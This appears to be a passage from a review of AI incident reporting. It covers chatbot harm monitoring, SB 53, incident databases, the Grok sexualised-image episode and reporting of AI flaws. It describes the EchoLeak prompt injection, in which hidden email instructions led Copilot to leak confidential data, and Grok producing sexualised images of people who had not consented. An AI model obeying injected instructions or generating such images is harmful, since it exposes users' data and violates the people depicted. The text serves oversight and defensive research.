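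An ordinary reporting trigger does not work for ongoing harm. A rule that requires escalation whenever people in several countries are being harmed produces constant alerts, which officials learn to ignore, but without any rule they never hear about the harm.

The paper proposes borrowing a method from finance. A bank expects some fraud every month, so it investigates when losses exceed a set tolerance. For chatbots, developers and regulators would first agree on categories of harm, because OpenAI's "signs of psychosis" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap but don't match. Developers would then measure each category continuously instead of publishing occasional studies, as they do now. Once a tolerance was set, a sudden spike, a sustained rise or a breach of a fixed limit would count as a reportable event. Such a rule might already have applied to Claude. Anthropic's researchers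 found severe disempowerment potential in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but it became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

Companies have enough data to detect a modest rise in flagged users. Suppose a developer checks a random million users each week and its software flags 700 of them. Chance would usually move that number by no more than about 50, so a rise of one-fifth, to 840, would be unmistakable. The Human Line Project was adding about 30 cases a month, so a rise of one-fifth would mean only six more, and chance could easily produce a change of ten. Reports from families therefore can't replace measurement by the company, but they can show what it should measure.

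The proposal also has a serious weakness. If the tolerance is defined relative to the current level of harm, a high but steady level never sets off the alarm. A company could double its users, and so double the number of people harmed, without changing the rate. Banks can reasonably tolerate some fraud because they bear much of the cost, but a chatbot company would be tolerating harm to other people. A fixed limit would work better, provided the company doesn't choose it. The company would still control the counting software, and a new version could make the rate appear to fall.

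Gomez and colleagues make a good argument for mandatory reporting. Developers hold evidence nobody else can see, but they have the least incentive to report it. For example, nobody outside OpenAI was likely to trace the Medicare breach to the company's agent.

### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and identifies seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. The last column of the table applies this scheme to SB 53.

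| Choice | Options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from incidents, or holding companies accountable | Some of both |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, companies, employees, outside groups, governments | Developers and the public report to the state |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Mainly safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Mostly harm |
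| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for the public |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Review, possible sharing and an annual summary |

People report more candidly when they are treated leniently, as in NASA's system for pilots, but a regulator that never punishes anyone can't hold a company to account. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both learning and accountability. They suggest building separate systems, such as a voluntary one for learning and a channel through which citizens' reports can lead to audits.

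Confidentiality involves a similar trade-off, because it encourages companies to be frank but prevents affected people from finding one another. A woman with an Essure implant could search MAUDE for other women's injuries, but a family using California's portal can't see whether another family has reported the same thing.

Accepting reports from more kinds of people gives a fuller picture but creates duplicates to sort out. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff identified most new incidents, but patients and their families helped identify some. In the American database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic service employees supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had also submitted. AI still depends largely on independent databases, which are voluntary, while eight of the nine industries do not rely on them alone.

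### Narrow and wide definitions

The best argument for a narrow definition is that a broad one could overwhelm a small agency, as Gailmard and colleagues warned. If OpenAI had to report each of the 560,000 ChatGPT users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, reviewing the reports for ten minutes each would take more than 2,300 full-time staff. Many of the reports would be false alarms, and an urgent warning could wait in the queue, as OpenAI's email did in an inbox for public tips. Reporting also costs companies money, and SB 53's preamble says the law is limited partly to spare smaller developers. A company that must report every minor fault may also stop looking for faults or avoid writing them down.

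These are good reasons not to require a separate report for every troubling conversation. They are much weaker objections to requiring one number a week, as tolerance-based monitoring would, or to letting the public voluntarily report a wider range of harms. Nobody would have to investigate each voluntary report, and an agency could still count them and look for patterns, as VAERS staff do with vaccines.

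A wide definition also protects against bad guesses about which harms will matter. SB 53 focuses on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These deserve attention, but the law could not have covered the ChatGPT update of April 2025 or the delusions that families were describing that spring. Reports of near misses are also valuable because they can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to start with transparency and gather the evidence that later regulation will need. That is a sensible way to regulate a new technology, but the evidence will cover only what meets the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The law requires another state department to recommend annual updates to three definitions concerning the models and companies covered, but not to this one. If hundreds of families use the portal to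 describe chatbot delusions, the annual summary need not mention them, and legislators could reasonably conclude that there was nothing to report.

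## Incident databases and outside researchers

Few AI incidents become public through mandatory reporting. Outsiders therefore rely largely on people who test the systems themselves and on public databases that volunteers and software compile from the news.

### How three databases collect incidents

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping to give AI the kind of shared record of failures that made flying safer (*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor, 2026). The database covers any event in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. Contributors submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide which to accept and which describe the same incident. By mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues,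 2026). 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the submissions, so the count depends partly on how much time those contributors had.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant stories. This monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The total is higher partly because the software works in four-day windows, so an article published a week after the first may be counted as a new incident.

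MIT's incident tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the database's reports and classifies each incident by cause, type of risk, severity and legal risk level. To check this method, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two human experts on ten incidents. The experts agreed only modestly on severity, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.31. After researchers refined the models' instructions, the best model matched the experts' level of agreement on every classification. But the researchers refined and tested the instructions on the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse on new ones.

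### How a quiet harm disappears

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass before a database includes it: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. One of their examples is a credit model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people who live in certain postcodes. Such a harm could disappear at any stage:

1. **Detection.** Each applicant sees only her own rejection. She doesn't know that the bank also rejected neighbours with good finances.
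2. **Attribution.** The letter may not mention a model, so she may blame her income or the bank's staff.
3. **Recording.** The bank stores each decision, but perhaps nobody compares the decisions by postcode before it deletes the files.
4. **Disclosure.** An employee who notices the pattern has little reason to publicise it, and no applicant can afford a lawyer.
5. **Capture.** If a local newspaper does investigate, someone who reads its language must submit the article, or the OECD's news service must include it.
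6. **Scope.** The editors are looking for an event, but this harm consists of thousands of ordinary rejections over several years.

Eventually the bank replaces the model, and nobody ever names the pattern.

These losses compound from stage to stage. Suppose a shocking chatbot answer has a 90% chance of passing each of the six stages, and a quiet harm has a 30% chance. About 53% of the shocking answers would reach the database, but only 0.07% of the quiet harms. If the two were equally common, the database would contain more than 700 shocking answers for every quiet harm.

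### Why a rising count does not show rising harm

The AI Incident Database held 962 incidents in March 2025, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). Its total had grown by about half in little more than a year. The growth could mean that AI systems had become more dangerous, that more people were using them, or that journalists and contributors were paying more attention.

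Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these explanations for chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. In the OECD's monitor, matching American entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. One of the 12 concerned OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, so a single entry could represent one death or thousands of conversations.

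They then estimated the totals from OpenAI's figures and surveys of chatbot use. Conversations in which Americans sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from roughly 4 million to 12 million, and those with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The total harm therefore increased even though the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%.

The direction is plausible, but the totals are not reliable. The researchers took the rate of bad answers from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests and applied it to ordinary conversations. They also assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. After allowing for error, they themselves gave only a 59% probability that use was rising while the risk per conversation fell.

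### Who appears in 499 incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC. Two researchers read each incident and recorded who was harmed, how they were harmed and what went wrong. Most incidents harmed people who were not using the system. Someone had used AI maliciously in 198 of the 499, often to impersonate a person, run a scam or make sexual images of someone without their knowledge.

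A reporting channel built into an app can miss people the app harms. For example, a person in a fake video can't press the thumbs-down button in the app that made it. Tests of a model's answers can miss the harm too, because the model may do exactly what its user wants and leave the user satisfied.

But the study can't show that most harm from AI falls on other people. Journalists readily write about deepfakes of celebrities but rarely about an employee who has gradually stopped thinking for herself. The researchers found only one case each of addiction, over-reliance and self-harm. They also assumed the worst when a report didn't make clear what had happened. For example, after a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, they treated the decision as a mistake. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents, covering all kinds of AI, found that the person using the system was usually the one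 harmed.

### The sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. On 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature for editing real photographs, according to The Independent. Users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. Interest rose sharply after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. In the next nine days Grok posted over 4.4 million images, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

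Women who found themselves in these pictures objected in public. "Immediately delete this," one wrote on 5 January, adding that she had not given permission. Posts like hers were evidence of whether the person pictured had agreed, which researchers couldn't tell from the images.

Because Grok posted the images in public, outsiders could also count them. The most quoted figure is 6,700 an hour, which Gomez and colleagues give as the peak rate of non-consensual sexual images. It comes from the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported her analysis on 7 January. Oh counted the "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images that the Grok account posted over 24 hours, from 5 to 6 January according to TechSpot. The figure is therefore an average for one day, and it includes images whose subjects may have consented.

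Three other groups made their own estimates. The New York Times used AI models to examine 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests.

| Who counted | What they counted | Share of images | Estimated total | Average per hour |
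|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | – | About 160,000 in one day | 6,700 |
| The New York Times | Sexualised images of women | 41% | 1.8 million in 9 days | 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3 million in 11 days | 11,400 |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal clothing | 53% | – | – |

If the two larger estimates are right, 6,700 was not the peak, because both give a higher average over more than a week. The estimates probably differ mostly because they use different definitions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would include Musk's picture of himself. In the AI Forensics sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, so images of women in minimal clothing made up roughly 43% of all images, close to the Times's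 figure.

The most serious estimate is based on the fewest images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000. With sampling error, the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture could put it outside that range.

None of these counts measures consent. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, the Center for Countering Digital Hate had not said how many people had agreed to their images. But the AI-written summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all three million as non-consensual. The monitor has a separate entry for later events, *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026). The database therefore records millions of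 images as at least two incidents, and it can also count a single faulty chatbot answer as an incident.

### What X changed and what retests found

On 9 January X restricted the image tool to paying subscribers, whom it could in theory identify. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Fortune (2026) that this would not help much, because people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods. On 14 January X said nobody could ask Grok's public account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

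Public images became much rarer, but the ban on bikini pictures did not cover Grok's own app and website. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and one another. They told it that the person in the picture had not consented, and sometimes that the person was vulnerable or had suffered abuse. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. Chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in ten. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every such request.

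The tests show what Grok would do but don't measure how often people asked it to. Outsiders could no longer estimate the total, because images made in the app or on the website were private unless someone shared them. The incident databases would also miss most of these images, since women can't report pictures of themselves that they haven't seen.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case on 12 January (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026), and the European Commission followed on 26 January. In February, Ofcom announced that, in addition to using complaints and company data, its researchers would test X and Grok from the regulator's own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. But the law Ofcom was enforcing covers the spread of illegal images on social media better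 than their creation by a standalone chatbot. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that Ofcom therefore could not include xAI in the investigation.

By 14 October Ofcom had not decided whether X had broken the law. It had found that some users who had not verified their age could see pornography on X, and X had since changed its systems to block this. Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content and X's handling of complaints, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

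Unlike in the ChatGPT and Claude cases, nobody needed months of records to find the fault in Grok. One request for a bikini picture would have revealed it, and rival chatbots already refused such requests. Outside evidence mattered because it showed how large the problem was and that the company's fix was incomplete.

### Everyday users as auditors

Some faults are obvious only to people with the right background. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes four workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawai'i, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. It opens with ChatGPT's account of Captain Cook, in which islanders welcomed him at first, tensions grew and the visit "ended tragically" with his death. Every sentence of that account could pass a fact-checking test, but it left out Cook's attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the diseases his crew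 brought, which killed thousands.

The teachers wanted tools that would trace where an answer came from, show whose perspective it reflected and flag problems. Zhao and colleagues argue that communities should do this work together, because a single teacher may lack the time or the cultural knowledge. The workshops produced designs but did not test whether the tools would find more faults. Community members can also disagree about what counts as misrepresentation, so a company would still have to decide whose judgement to follow.

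### Reporting flaws without getting sued

A flaw report describes a fault that someone can demonstrate, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Testers would use a standard form, developers would promise not to punish people who test in good faith, and a shared channel would pass reports to everyone who needs them. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well work on another's, so telling only the first company leaves the others' users exposed.

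Outside researchers do need legal protection. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, alleging that it had illegally collected data from X for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, but an appeal was still pending when the group counted Grok's images. A company's promise would not remove every legal risk, though. In Britain, making a sexualised image of someone without consent can be a crime, whatever the developer has agreed to. The Reuters reporters largely avoided this problem by using their own faces.

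Developers have several reasons to be wary of outside reports:

- **Privacy.** A report may contain other people's messages. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) suggests removing personal details from the report and showing complete records only to investigators who need them.
- **Security.** A published trick can spread before the company has fixed the fault. Security researchers usually deal with this by telling the company first and publishing later. This works less well when the harm is already happening, since the women in Grok's images needed people to know at once.
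- **Noise.** Vague and duplicate reports waste staff time. A form that asks for the model version, the exact prompt and the answer would let staff reproduce a fault and merge duplicates.

McGregor adds a fourth, which may be the strongest. A company that writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone creates a document that the victim's lawyers can demand in court. He recommends that in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This might well make products safer, but it would leave injured people with less evidence. He recommends that governments start with security incidents, because companies and officials already cooperate on those, but an agency that did so would have had little to say about flattery, delusions or biased lending.

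### What investigators need when an agent causes harm

An AI agent takes actions, such as sending emails or running code, so its final answer may reveal little about what went wrong. Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of record that an investigator would need:

- **Activity logs**, including the user's request, the web pages and emails the agent read, its written reasoning, each action and the time.
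- **System records**, including the exact model version, the developer's standing instructions and any recent changes.
- **Tool records**, including which programs and accounts the agent could use, what it did with them and any errors they returned.

They illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's emails. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would disclose confidential data without the victim clicking on anything. The public notices explain the attack but not why Copilot followed the instructions. The email, Copilot's intermediate steps and the design of its filters would help show whether it had mistaken the instructions for the user's or recognised them as suspicious and followed them anyway. Its written reasoning might help too, though this doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision.

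Keeping complete logs is expensive and intrusive. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing them for a limited period by default, and longer if an investigation begins or the agent does risky work. They cite Anthropic's 30-day default, which could be too short for people who learn of harm late, as Services Australia did with the Medicare breach.

### Whether the reports changed anything

There is very little evidence that a database entry has changed a product. Since 2023 the AI Incident Database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response from the company involved. Richards and colleagues looked at 163 tagged reports about 48 incidents and found that only five were official statements a company had volunteered. The rest were mainly quotations given to journalists or reactions from other people. None of the five included specifics about what the company would do differently.

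The database records some real changes. Detroit's police tightened their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, but the lawsuit is much more likely to have caused this than the database entry. The OECD's first Grok entry cited here dates from 23 January, after X had announced both of its restrictions. McGregor makes a better case that his project influenced policy, since the OECD based its common framework for reporting incidents partly on the project's work. The framework may improve how governments collect reports in future, but he acknowledges that companies and governments have not shared incidents as he had hoped.

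EchoLeak, a vulnerability that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it, is a clearer success for flaw reports. The researchers could demonstrate an attack, and Microsoft could repair the vulnerability without first establishing that anyone had been harmed. Residents of the penalised postcodes, by contrast, would have to prove a pattern across thousands of decisions, using records only the bank holds.
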